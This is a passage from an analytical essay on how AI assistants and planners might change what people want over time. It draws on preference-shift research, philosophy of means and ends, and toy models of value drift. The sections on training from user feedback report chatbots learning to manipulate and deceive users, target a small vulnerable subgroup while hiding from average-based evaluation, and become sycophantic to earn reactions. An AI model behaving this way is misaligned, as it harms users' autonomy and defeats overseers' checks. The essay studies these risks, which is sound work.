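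*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a simulation that suggests what lock-in might look like across a society. Each simulated person has an AI assistant with a model of the person's values. The model updates gradually, so it always describes a somewhat earlier self, and the assistant's influence pulls the person back towards that self. Meanwhile, people try to adapt as conditions in society change.

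The equations allow a simple estimate of the delay. Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull and λ the fraction of the gap between its model and the person's current values that it closes at each step. If conditions change at a steady rate, everyone's values move together and random variation is set aside, people end up lagging behind conditions by

lag with an assistant = lag without one × (1 + α/λ)

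With α at 0.2, the lag triples when λ is 0.1 but grows by only a quarter when λ is 0.8. An assistant that faithfully serves people's out-of-date values can therefore hold them back more than one that keeps up as their values change.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches the ones they hold, so they go on trusting it even if both are out of date in the same way. The simulation contains no data from real users, and it assumes that some set of values suits each period best, which many people would dispute. But it shows how an assistant can influence people by keeping their values from changing. For example, a council might have come to care more about flood defences if its planner had not kept offering what the council asked for in year one.

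### Which training methods does this describe?

Carroll and colleagues match the objectives they study to methods in use. How to choose among such objectives is a separate question, but the matches are relevant to whether today's systems have any incentive to change what their users want.

| Whose judgment counts | Training it resembles | What the AI does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | Converts him if three or more steps count |
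| The user at the end | Chatbot training in which people compare finished responses | Converts him even if only one step counts |
| The user at the start | Learning what people reward once, then training on long interactions | Leaves him as he was, whichever way that was |
| The user now, counting only the next step | Short-sighted recommenders, and the same chatbot training | Leaves him alone unless he is already converted |

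In the second row, the AI never takes the initial loss of 100, because the final Bob judges everything, including the step that converted him, and he approves of that step.

Carroll and colleagues match the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons to two rows that give opposite answers about Bob, though they say that all their matches depend on simplifications. The training resembles the second row because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them, and the fourth because each judgment covers only a short exchange. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points out that judgments from single sessions are cheap to collect but overemphasise how a response feels at the time.

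Another mismatch, between the paid raters who judge a chatbot's answers in the standard training method and the people who later use it, matters more for the council. The AI may learn to flatter or mislead raters, and it may then treat users the same way. But changing a user's preferences cannot raise a score that developers have already calculated. Such changes can raise the score only if training includes what those users do later. Recommenders that learn continually from clicks come closest to meeting this condition, and chatbots come closer when developers train them on feedback from users.

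### Training on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users played by language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one set of conversations, the users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Through training, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

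As in Bob's example, the chatbot influenced the user first and got better ratings later, and it learned to do this without anyone programming it to manipulate people. But the conversations were only two turns long, and Williams and colleagues wrote the rule that made harmful choices pleasant, a part of the setup they describe as unrealistic. The chatbot changed a decision, perhaps by changing the user's beliefs, and the study didn't test for a lasting change in what the user wanted.

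In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot also learned to encourage harmful wishes in users who rewarded it for doing so, even when they made up only 2 percent of users. It recognised them from details of their background and treated everyone else properly, so researchers looking at an average across all users could easily miss the behaviour. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others.

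*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Meta's chatbot that used feedback from real users. Users can attach a heart to a response, but do so for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and made its predictions part of the chatbot's training score, alongside helpfulness and safety. In live tests, hearts rose by 9.7 percent when the prediction had a small weight and by 28 percent when it had a larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

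The chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly", and pushing too hard for hearts led it to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". That phrase could attract hearts from people whose preferences had not changed. Han and colleagues counted reactions but did not ask whether anyone had come to want a warmer chatbot, a question the month-long British trial of relationship-seeking AI did ask. The argument from incentives is generally weaker when an AI can raise its score by changing its own manner, because it then has less to gain from changing its users, which is slower.

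The researchers chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Training on that signal can therefore favour whatever brings people back, including a growing attachment, even though it scores only one response at a time.

Simulated users could extend the horizon further. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests recommenders against a simulator over ten rounds of engagement. The simulator's predictions depend on a user's history, and they changed when the researchers changed old five-star ratings to one star. The paper describes the simulator as a useful stand-in for real feedback and "not an oracle". If such simulators could predict how tastes respond to recommendations, training could discover strategies like Bob's before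 any real user encountered them. Developers could also use the simulators to detect those strategies, as Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022.

Developers would probably retrain a budget planner each year on the latest votes rather than wait thirty years to finish training it. Each version would then be trained only for the next vote, so it would gain nothing from changing what later councils want. But it would still learn from councillors whom earlier versions had influenced, and offer them more of what they had come to choose.

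## Can people keep setting the ends while AI supplies the means?

Someone who relies on an AI planner may reply that they only ask it for means. Suppose a woman tells a planner she wants to work thirty hours a week and keep the rest of her time for friends and music. The planner drafts timetables, she picks one, and after a year she checks whether she saw much of her friends. She chose the end before any timetable existed, and she judges the results by it. On this view, a more capable planner would find her better timetables but could not change what she wants, just as a better map could not change where a traveller wants to go.

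The reply combines two claims. One is that finding means is a different job from choosing ends, so a person can hand over the search for means and still choose the ends. The other is that the person's ends stay the same while someone else finds the means. Philosophers have given good reasons to think that the jobs differ, but that doesn't guarantee that the ends stay the same.

### Hume and Aristotle on means

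The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, and that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A person can learn by reasoning that one thing causes another, but this matters to her only if she already cares about the effect. Reasoning can also correct a desire by showing that she was wrong about the thing she wanted, or that her way of getting it won't work. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop wanting it once someone convinces him that it isn't. If a desire involves no such mistake, Hume thought, no argument can show it to be unreasonable.

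People's reasons for acting have to stop somewhere. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. He wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Or he may want health so that he can work, work so that he can earn money, and money for the pleasure it buys, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. On this view, an AI planner can help him exercise and earn money, but it has no influence on his aversion to pain or his desire for pleasure.

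However, Hume also thought that ends can change. In *Of the effects of custom*, he wrote that nothing does more than custom and repetition to strengthen or weaken our passions. Repeating an action makes it easier, and then makes people inclined to do it. That ease can give them a taste for something they first found harsh, although too much ease makes pleasant things dull. So Hume's theory implies that a planner can't argue the woman out of wanting evenings with her friends, but thirty years of timetables that put work first might accustom her to wanting fewer.

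Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor takes healing as a given, a statesman takes law and order as a given, and each works out how to achieve it. The passage is usually read as supporting a division of labour between setting ends and finding means, but the philosopher Agnes Callard explains that the end only has to stay fixed during a deliberation, which may be as short as an appointment. A doctor who takes healing for granted when treating a patient may have deliberated years earlier about whether to become a doctor.

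According to Callard, Aristotle also differs from Hume in holding that health or wealth gained by vicious methods stops being good for the person who gains it. On this view, choosing means well depends on the chooser's character, which makes the choice harder to hand over. If the planner freed the woman's evenings by passing her work to a colleague who was ill, the hours she gained would not give her the life she wanted.

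"Means" is also a narrow translation of Aristotle's Greek phrase, which covers the parts of an end as well as the tools for reaching it. Dinner with friends is part of friendship, while the bus ride to the restaurant is only a means. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, therefore takes Aristotle's notion of choice to cover different ways of specifying a person's end. Scholars disagree about how much reasoning about ends Aristotle allowed, but if Wiggins is right, whoever picks the "means" often decides what the end consists of.

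### Ends that take shape along the way

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people form their goals while acting rather than in advance. As Kanwal and Tran summarise his view, these goals are provisional "ends-in-view", which people adjust as they see the results. Someone might take up the piano to accompany a choir, discover while practising that she prefers playing alone, and drop the choir. She could hardly have set the goal of playing alone beforehand, because she found it through practising, which was the means to her original goal.

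If Dewey was right, people who hand over the search for means also lose chances to revise their ends. A woman who drafts her own timetable finds that rehearsals clash with her friends' free evenings, and has to ask herself which matters more. If an AI planner settles the clash before she sees it, she doesn't have to ask. Her ends might then change less because nothing prompts her to reconsider them, or they might change in response to whichever clashes the planner does show her.

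Dewey's view also makes many changes in people's aims seem healthy. A person who gives up an aim after finding out what achieving it would involve has learned something. That isn't a preference change by the definition used for the town council, because new facts explain it.

Some ends are too vague to guide a choice until someone makes them specific. Suppose everyone in a town wants it to be healthy. The town will build clinics if the AI planner compares plans by hospital waiting times, pavements if it compares them by how many people walk to work, and day centres if it counts the old people who go a week without seeing anyone. Thirty years later these would be very different towns, though the residents of each could truthfully say they had pursued health all along.

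People can sensibly work out what a vague end means in practice. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a Harvard dissertation, argues that people can specify their ends rationally and reconcile them with one another, and that making an end more concrete before acting on it often helps. In the healthy town, though, the planner did most of the specifying, and the residents may not have noticed that there was anything to specify.

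The planner filled a gap in residents' preferences, so it need not have changed any of them. A survey that asked residents every year whether they valued health would show no change. To detect the planner's influence, researchers would have to give similar towns different planners, then ask residents to choose between shorter waits and safer pavements without showing them any plans.

Schools show how this can happen without AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how political pressure focuses attention on standardised test scores, which narrows the options that parents and voters consider. The debate then turns to raising scores, and nobody expresses a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens.

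### Reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) defines reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Winner thinks that people in societies that depend on large technical systems rarely start with an end, pick a tool to achieve it and judge the results by that original end. Most people encounter such a system only as consumers of its products and take no part in setting its goals or choosing among designs.

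Of Winner's examples, the fashion for speed reading comes closest to showing a change in what people want. He contrasts its emphasis on words per minute with Nietzsche's advice that readers take a walk to ponder what they have read. Someone who used to read for reflection and now reads for speed has carried a standard from work into the rest of life, and may apply it even when no one is measuring their speed.

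Winner also describes how the desire to move about becomes a desire to own a car, and how the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service and the national network behind it. In these cases, people's ends may not have changed. A man in a town built for cars needs one to visit his friends, but he might sell it if a good train service opened.

American pupils spent much of their final year practising for the College Board's multiple-choice entrance exams. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the exams didn't require it. Those teachers evidently still cared about writing, so the exams may have changed what people taught and studied without changing what they valued.

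Other examples concern organisations. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a series of new projects, from a space shuttle to asteroid colonies. Winner thinks the underlying argument was always that the team and its equipment should be kept together. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis, which he calls "double reverse adaptation". The advertising may have changed what households wanted. The NASA example shows only that an agency looked for new goals to suit its existing equipment and staff.

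Winner offers these cases as illustrations. He suggests testing the theory by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits it, but he doesn't attempt this. He also says that reverse adaptation is neither universal nor inherently wrong. He grants that people's needs have always depended on what their society offers, and he doesn't call the desire for an automatic garage door opener false. He objects that such needs are "not autonomous", because companies now stimulate them more deliberately than in any earlier period.

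The French writer Jacques Ellul, on whom Winner draws heavily, gives a reason to distrust even ends that stay the same. He argues that when means become very effective, people assume they already know their ends and concentrate on technique. They keep talking about happiness and justice, but the words no longer affect what they decide. The woman might type "friends and music" at the top of her request every January for thirty years, long after the phrase had stopped ruling out any timetable.

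Ends can also turn into means. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from Winner's book, quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that things people once valued for their own sake become worthwhile only if they help achieve something else. If the woman's timetables always listed evenings with friends under "recovery", she might come to value them for making her more productive on Monday. She would still see her friends, so a record of her evenings would not show the change.

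### Why people's ends might hold

Even if timetables and plans affect what people want, they may affect only minor wants. Kanwal and Tran describe research that treats preferences as layers, with immediate wants and practical goals above identities and values. People in different cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and these persist for a long time. An AI might change someone's taste in music without changing how benevolent they are. People's wishes in PRISM-X stayed stable over two years, which fits this view, although those wishes were about AI models.

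The surveys in reunified Germany showed that values change between generations. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people form their core values under the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values change as younger people replace older ones. If that is right, an AI planner is less likely to change the values of people who start using it at forty than to shape those of children who grow up with it.

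But abstract values are stable partly because they leave many choices open. Kanwal and Tran note that values shape broad patterns of choice without determining them uniquely. One benevolent person gives her evenings to her friends, while another works overtime and gives the pay to charity. A planner could move someone from the first life to the second without making her any less benevolent, but she might still consider it a large change.

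A planner is also only one influence among many. The woman has friends who complain when she doesn't turn up, and perhaps a sister who thinks she works too much. She may also push back if the planner pushes too openly. In his 1966 theory of "reactance", the psychologist Jack Brehm, who had devised the free-choice experiment ten years earlier, proposed that people who feel that something threatens a freedom they value become motivated to restore it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects some people to react this way to AI systems that seem prescriptive or watchful, and others to grow attached to them.

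Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, depends on people noticing the pressure and minding it. When an investigator explained the defaults to patients in the advance-directive trial, almost none of them changed their choices. A bias of an hour or so in a timetable would be harder to notice than a ticked box on a form.

Finally, better means can help people find out what they want. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant about health. The assistant learns that by health he means "vitality and joy", not living as long as possible, so it can stop suggesting ways to lengthen his life. The AI has helped him set his own end more precisely than he could have alone.

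This is a hypothetical example of what future systems might do. An assistant that helps a man find words for his end may be supplying those words itself. Had it suggested "calm and control", he might have agreed to that too. Researchers could check by having several assistants open the conversation with different suggestions. If users reached the same answer whichever assistant they had, the answer would probably be theirs.

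### When the surrounding culture changes too

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, casts doubt on how long these other influences would remain independent of AI. It mainly argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served human preferences fairly well, partly because they needed human workers, voters and consumers. That dependence weakens as AI replaces human labour and thought. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), these losses of control may reinforce each other, because economic power shapes cultural narratives and cultural shifts alter economic and political behaviour.

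The argument about culture bears most directly on ends, since people learn many of them from stories, ideals and each other. Until now, culture has had to keep people productive enough to stay alive, and groups whose ideas failed to do this were at a disadvantage. Once AI can do the work, that constraint disappears. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and some of it might exploit their psychological weaknesses. If that happened, the woman's friends and favourite novels might come to influence her in the same direction as her planner, instead of counteracting it.

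*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts the point about the lost constraint but finds the argument about culture unconvincing. It argues that even if AI supplies most culture, people will still control the demand for it as long as they have the money. People whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose things that help them flourish will do well, and others, including later generations, will copy them. The notes concede that this argument is not conclusive.

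Copying works as a safeguard only if people can still recognise a flourishing life. If their idea of a good life has drifted too, they may admire a neighbour who works sixty hours a week because his planner advised it. Some signs of doing badly, such as illness and loneliness, would be hard to mistake, so the safeguard is probably stronger against harmful ways of living than against harmless ones that people would once have rejected.

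Marginal Revolution questions whether humans were ever in control, and predicts that competing AI systems, companies and countries will continue to keep one another in check. Competition could also protect people's ends, since planners with different biases would partly offset one another. But if companies train rival planners on similar measures, such as clicks or renewed subscriptions, the planners might develop similar biases without colluding.

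Jedlička objects that the paper includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it, leaving out people's ability to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička therefore expects societies to diverge, with some people defending AI and others resisting it, instead of sliding smoothly into dependence.

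This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody objects. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. People may also resist losing a job more readily than a change in their own wants. The textile workers knew what the power looms threatened, but someone who has gradually come to want longer hours may not feel she has lost anything.

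A later essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, responds to people who expect one part of society to correct another. Each correction is plausible by itself, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states. But the same decline in reliance on humans affects economies, states and culture at once, and each correction puts more strain on the system that has to make it.

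### A simple model of drift

Much of this disagreement is about amounts, and a small model helps to show which amounts matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be how many more hours of work a week the woman wants than she did at the start, judged by what she would choose without the planner and on the same facts. Each year, the planner's timetables contain d more hours than she currently wants. Her goals move by a fraction k of that distance. Her friends, family and second thoughts pull them back by a fraction a of the total shift so far:

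next year's x = x + kd − ax

With no pull back, the shift after t years is simply kdt, and it grows for as long as she uses the planner. With pull back, it is

x = (kd ÷ a) × [1 − (1 − a)ᵗ]

which levels off at kd/a, where the yearly push and the yearly pull are equal. Suppose d is one hour and k is 0.05, so that her goals move by three minutes in the first year. After thirty years without pull back, she wants to work 1.5 hours more than she did at the start. If a is also 0.05, the shift is about 0.79 hours, or 47 minutes, and it never exceeds one hour.

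In this version, the timetables stay ahead of her as her goals change. If they instead stayed fixed at 31 hours, her goals would move by k(1 − x) each year. They would move more slowly as they approached 31 hours and could never pass it.

| Years | Plans stay ahead, no pull back | Plans stay ahead, pull back | Plans fixed, no pull back | Plans fixed, pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
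| 30 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

After three years, the four cases differ by less than a minute of work a week. A short trial could therefore measure how hard the planner pushes and still reveal almost nothing about where people would end up, because that depends mainly on how strong the pull back is and whether the plans keep moving.

The two middle columns are identical because a moving planner opposed by a pull of 0.05 produces the same equation as a fixed planner with no opposition. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to record the timetables as well as the woman's goals. After thirty years, the timetables would contain about 31.8 hours in one case and 31 in the other.

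If developers retrain a planner every year on people's latest choices and it keeps some bias of its own, it would behave like the one that stays ahead. A planner that always works from the woman's original request would behave more like the fixed one, but it might serve preferences she no longer has.

The arguments about culture are then claims about k, d and a. If people's values are as stable as some psychologists think, k is small. If rival planners lean in different directions, d averages close to zero for people who use several of them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear that a will fall. If it fell from 0.05 to 0.01 in the example, the shift's eventual limit would rise from one hour to five, although the shift after thirty years would be only 1.3 hours. Jedlička gives reasons to expect that a will rise once people notice what is happening.

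Real influence is unlikely to be this regular. The woman would probably reject a sixty-hour timetable, so k may shrink, or even become negative, when plans are far from what she wants. In that case, plans slightly beyond what she wants would change her more than bold ones. Habits could instead make k grow, since working longer hours might leave her with fewer friends and so less reason to want free time.

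### What independent ends would require

Independence should mean that what people come to want does not depend on what their planner favours. If the woman had used a planner that favoured shorter hours, she should have ended up wanting roughly the same life. People's ends can still change without a loss of independence, as the pianist's did when she dropped her choir.

To keep setting the ends, people would need to describe them precisely enough to rule out some plans. "At least three evenings a week with friends" rules out timetables that "friends and music" would allow. People would also need some practice drafting plans themselves, because they would discover conflicts between their ends as they did so. They would need friends, books or institutions whose values didn't come from the AI planner, and the power to reject every plan it offered. They could do all this while still using AI,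 and a planner that asked good questions could help them describe their ends.

Nobody has measured k, d or a for people who use AI planners. The distance d would be the easiest to measure. Researchers could ask people what they want before they see any plans, then compare their answers with what the planner offers. A trial like the one with Saturday outings could estimate k while people used the planner, then estimate a after they lost access to it.

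The nearest existing estimate of a comes from the Americans who moved to another state, whose remaining attachment to their old grocery brands faded by about 3 percent a year. If a is 0.03 instead of 0.05, the woman's shift would be about one hour after thirty years and would level off at 1.7 hours. But her friends matter more to her than a brand of coffee, so they might pull her back much faster than new neighbours change what someone buys, unless her friends have all been using the same planner.

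## Which preferences should count, and how could AI influence on them be limited?

Suppose that after thirty years with her planner, the woman who once wanted a thirty-hour week now wants thirty-five hours and enjoys working them. She would say today that the planner had served her well, but her younger self would have turned this life down. Comparing her planner with others could show that it caused the change, but not that the change was bad, since good teachers and friends also change what people want.

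Carroll and colleagues describe a smaller case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries raises satisfaction more than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. We can't judge the assistant by her satisfaction, because the assistant produced it by changing how she feels about her diet.

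### Neither self is a safe judge

One answer is to side with the earlier self, whom the AI had not yet influenced. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, an assistant that sides with Derek's earlier self keeps him writing poetry for years while he hates it. Siding with the later self would spare Derek, but it would also mean approving of what happened to Alice.

Parfit argued that people cannot in practice avoid the problem by judging a life as a whole, from no particular time, because they always judge from some point in time.

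Even a better formula may be unable to tell good preference changes from bad ones. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants them, even for the next time she is tired. Many people would think the trainer right to nudge her. Yet her case has exactly the same mathematical structure as that of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Any formula that uses only this structure must treat both cases the same way, so if it stops the AI from converting Bob, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

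A full account of what Bob and Diana care about might distinguish their cases. But someone would have to decide what that account includes, and people wanted the formula so that they could avoid such decisions. Diana's case isn't clear-cut either. She may have good reason to want an evening on the couch, in which case the trainer is just being paternalistic.

### Sour grapes, hindsight and compromise

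In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to discuss adaptive preferences, which shift, without the person intending it, to fit what is available. His argument counts against using satisfaction as a standard. If people come to want whatever they can get, their contentment is weak evidence that what they get is good. A worse set of options might have left them just as content. A woman whose timetables never include a free Wednesday may stop wanting one, and then report that her timetables suit her.

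Adapting can also be sensible. A singer who loses her voice and comes to love teaching has adapted to what is available, and few people would tell her to keep longing for the stage. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences against the charge of irrationality. But the singer could no longer perform, whereas the free Wednesdays were possible all along and the planner left them off the list. Elster's argument is therefore strongest when whoever lists the options also decides what counts as available.

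The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to trust the later self instead. Some experiences, such as having a child, change people in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand, so the earlier self may be a poor judge of them. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to argue that holding people to their current values could prevent the experiences through which values often change. Paul and Cass Sunstein considered what this means for nudges, which designers often defend as leaving people better off "as judged by themselves". That standard becomes ambiguous when a nudge changes the person doing the judging. On Carroll and colleagues' reading, Paul and Sunstein rely on the person's judgment after the nudge.

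Alice's assistant would be acceptable under that rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can cause the person to approve of it, and proposed a stricter test that requires the person to think the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Alice's assistant fails this test because she objects beforehand, and Derek's fails because he objects afterwards. The test also blocks some changes people would be grateful for. For example, a man might lose his prejudices after meeting a new neighbour he would have refused to meet, but this change would fail the test because he didn't approve in advance.

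The result also depends on how often someone applies the test. Suppose that every year, however long she already works, the woman thinks ten more minutes of work a week would be worth the extra pay, and a year later she is glad of the change. Each yearly change then passes the test, because she approves of it both before and after. But after thirty years, the changes add up to five extra hours a week, which she would have refused at the start. Whoever applies the test therefore has to compare the start and end of the whole period, as well as each pair of neighbouring years.

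In an earlier book, Pettigrew proposed a compromise for people making decisions about their own lives. They should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value, so that no self has a veto. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores a year as a poet at 10, the disappointed Derek scores it at −10, and both score a year of his old life at 0. If w is the weight on the ambitious Derek, then

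value of a year as a poet = 10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10

He should become a poet if w is above 0.5. Thoughtful people already plan in a similar way, for example when they save for an older self whose tastes they can't fully share.

Setting the weights is the hard part. If Derek always gives 0.6 to his current self, becoming a poet is worth 2 while he is ambitious, so he starts. Once he hates it, his ambitious self's weight drops to 0.4, a year of poetry is worth −2, and he stops. If his ambition returns, he starts again. Carroll and colleagues point out that reassessing the weights at each decision can lead to inconsistent plans like this. They also doubt that weights and scores are separate. Bob's low score for becoming a conspiracy theorist may already reflect how little he wants his happy, converted self to count.

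If each of a person's selves counts in proportion to how long it lasts, an AI that can influence Bob can give his converted self most of the weight by converting him early. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, but it lets the earlier self decide how much the later ones matter.

### When consent depends on the planner

Many economists would rather rely on consent than rank people's selves. Viktor Vanberg, a German economist, argues that people's voluntary and informed choices are what count, and that people can choose only on the preferences they have at the time. Advisers who know better may offer information but may not overrule anyone. On this view, a council that renews its planner's contract every year for thirty years has approved the arrangement thirty times.

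But the planner may have helped produce the later approvals, and consent best justifies an arrangement when people's willingness to consent arose independently of it. Supplying more information doesn't fully restore that independence, because whoever supplies it must choose what to put first and what to leave out. In the advance-directive trial described earlier, hardly any patients changed their choices even after an investigator explained the default.

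Another German economist, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, accepts that people constantly influence what others want, and asks when the resulting preferences still deserve respect. He argues that several influences must compete, so that none has a monopoly. A citizen's opinions deserve more respect if he has heard from rival newspapers, churches and friends than if he has heard from a single source.

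Competition helps only people who can make use of it. Someone facing hundreds of options may accept the default, and that choice may feel less like their own than one made from ten options. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes the opportunities people have from their control over how they choose, and counts both as freedom. On his view, the freedom to examine and revise one's preferences is valuable in itself.

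Consent is therefore a matter of degree. The council's thirtieth renewal shows little consent if the planner has supplied every budget the councillors have ever read. It shows more if they have seen budgets from other sources, know how to draft one and have had time to argue about what the town is for.

### Eight ways of scoring an AI

Developers have to choose which preferences count, because every training objective relies on somebody's judgment at a particular time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in their model of changing rewards. Derek's case is a useful test of these objectives because rules that look cautious do badly in it.

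| Objective | Whose preferences score the AI | Main failure | What the AI does with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any influence that the final self approves | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, or serves them at the later self's expense | Makes him a poet |
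| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still push them off it | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves nothing to do, and rules out good influence too | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the AI worse at long tasks | Makes him a poet |
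| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person | Depends on which Derek they pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction | Leaves him alone |

The AI's strategy in the final-reward row is odd because it encourages Derek to be a poet for years and then stops just before the end. If he ended as a poet, he would condemn everything that had led there. Without the encouragement, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns, so when he gives his verdict at the end, he is delighted to have spent so long as a poet.

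The natural-shifts objective does badly for a different reason. Without the AI's influence, Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the objective uses his ambitious preferences to score everything the AI does. So even perfect knowledge of how someone's preferences would have developed without AI isn't enough to protect them.

Under three objectives, the AI leaves Derek alone. Under one of these, real-time reward, it converts Bob, and under the other two it leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues present their verdicts on such cases as their own judgments and say readers may disagree.

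Privileged reward can give the right answer in every case, but only if somebody supplies the right preferences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This standard is attractive, but an AI would have to guess what the idealised Alice wants because nobody can ask her, and its guess might depend on the same training that taught it to soothe the real Alice.

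### A rule that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing a judge by requiring all of them to agree. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in state of mind θ would expect to give if the AI followed strategy π, with θ judging every step. The strategy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could come to have

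where π_noop is the strategy of doing nothing. In words, none of the person's possible selves would rather the AI had stayed out of it. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is stable only if no party would do better by leaving.

Doing nothing always passes this test, so the "Pareto" part also requires choosing, from the strategies that pass, one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another.

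Suppose a town council might come to prioritize either meeting places or roads, and its planner has four options. The invented numbers show how much better or worse each option is than having no planner.

| What the planner does | Judged by places-first council | Judged by roads-first council | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an accounting error | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Sends reminders of deadlines | +1 | +1 | Yes |
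| Moves money to roads | −4 | +5 | No |
| Moves money to the library | +5 | −4 | No |

Under the rule, the planner should find the accounting error, because both councils prefer that to the reminders. But it may not address the split between roads and the library, which is what the council wanted help with. The rule permits nothing in Bob's case, because anything that pleases one version of him displeases the other.

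The rule counts the preferences of every self a person could become, including selves that only the AI could bring about. The more ways an AI can change someone, the more of these selves there are and the harder it is to satisfy them all. A reading tutor could fail the rule because a clumsy version of it might turn a child into someone who hates books and would have preferred no tutor. The rule can therefore prohibit things that almost everyone would want an AI to do, although it seems right that a more persuasive AI should face stricter limits.

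Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is conservative, but reply that if no action is good in everyone's view, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That reply is reasonable for Bob's recommender but less persuasive for a chatbot that helps people stop drinking, where doing nothing also harms people.

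### Capping how far preferences move

Kanwal and Tran would let AI systems influence people within limits. They compare what a person comes to want with the AI to what the person would have come to want under a baseline, such as minimal intervention:

gap(t) = d(average preferences at time t with the AI, average preferences at time t under the baseline)

The function d measures the distance between the two sets of preferences, and "average" means the average over the ways things might turn out. There are two caps:

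gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

B is a budget for influence over the whole period, and δ_max limits the gap at any one step.

Suppose the woman would keep wanting a 30-hour working week without a planner, and that the planner adds three minutes (0.05 hours) a year to the weekly hours she wants. Let d be the simple difference in hours, with B set at 2 and δ_max at 0.4 hours (24 minutes).

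| Year | Gap, gradual planner | Running total | Gap, sudden planner | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.40 | 3.60 |

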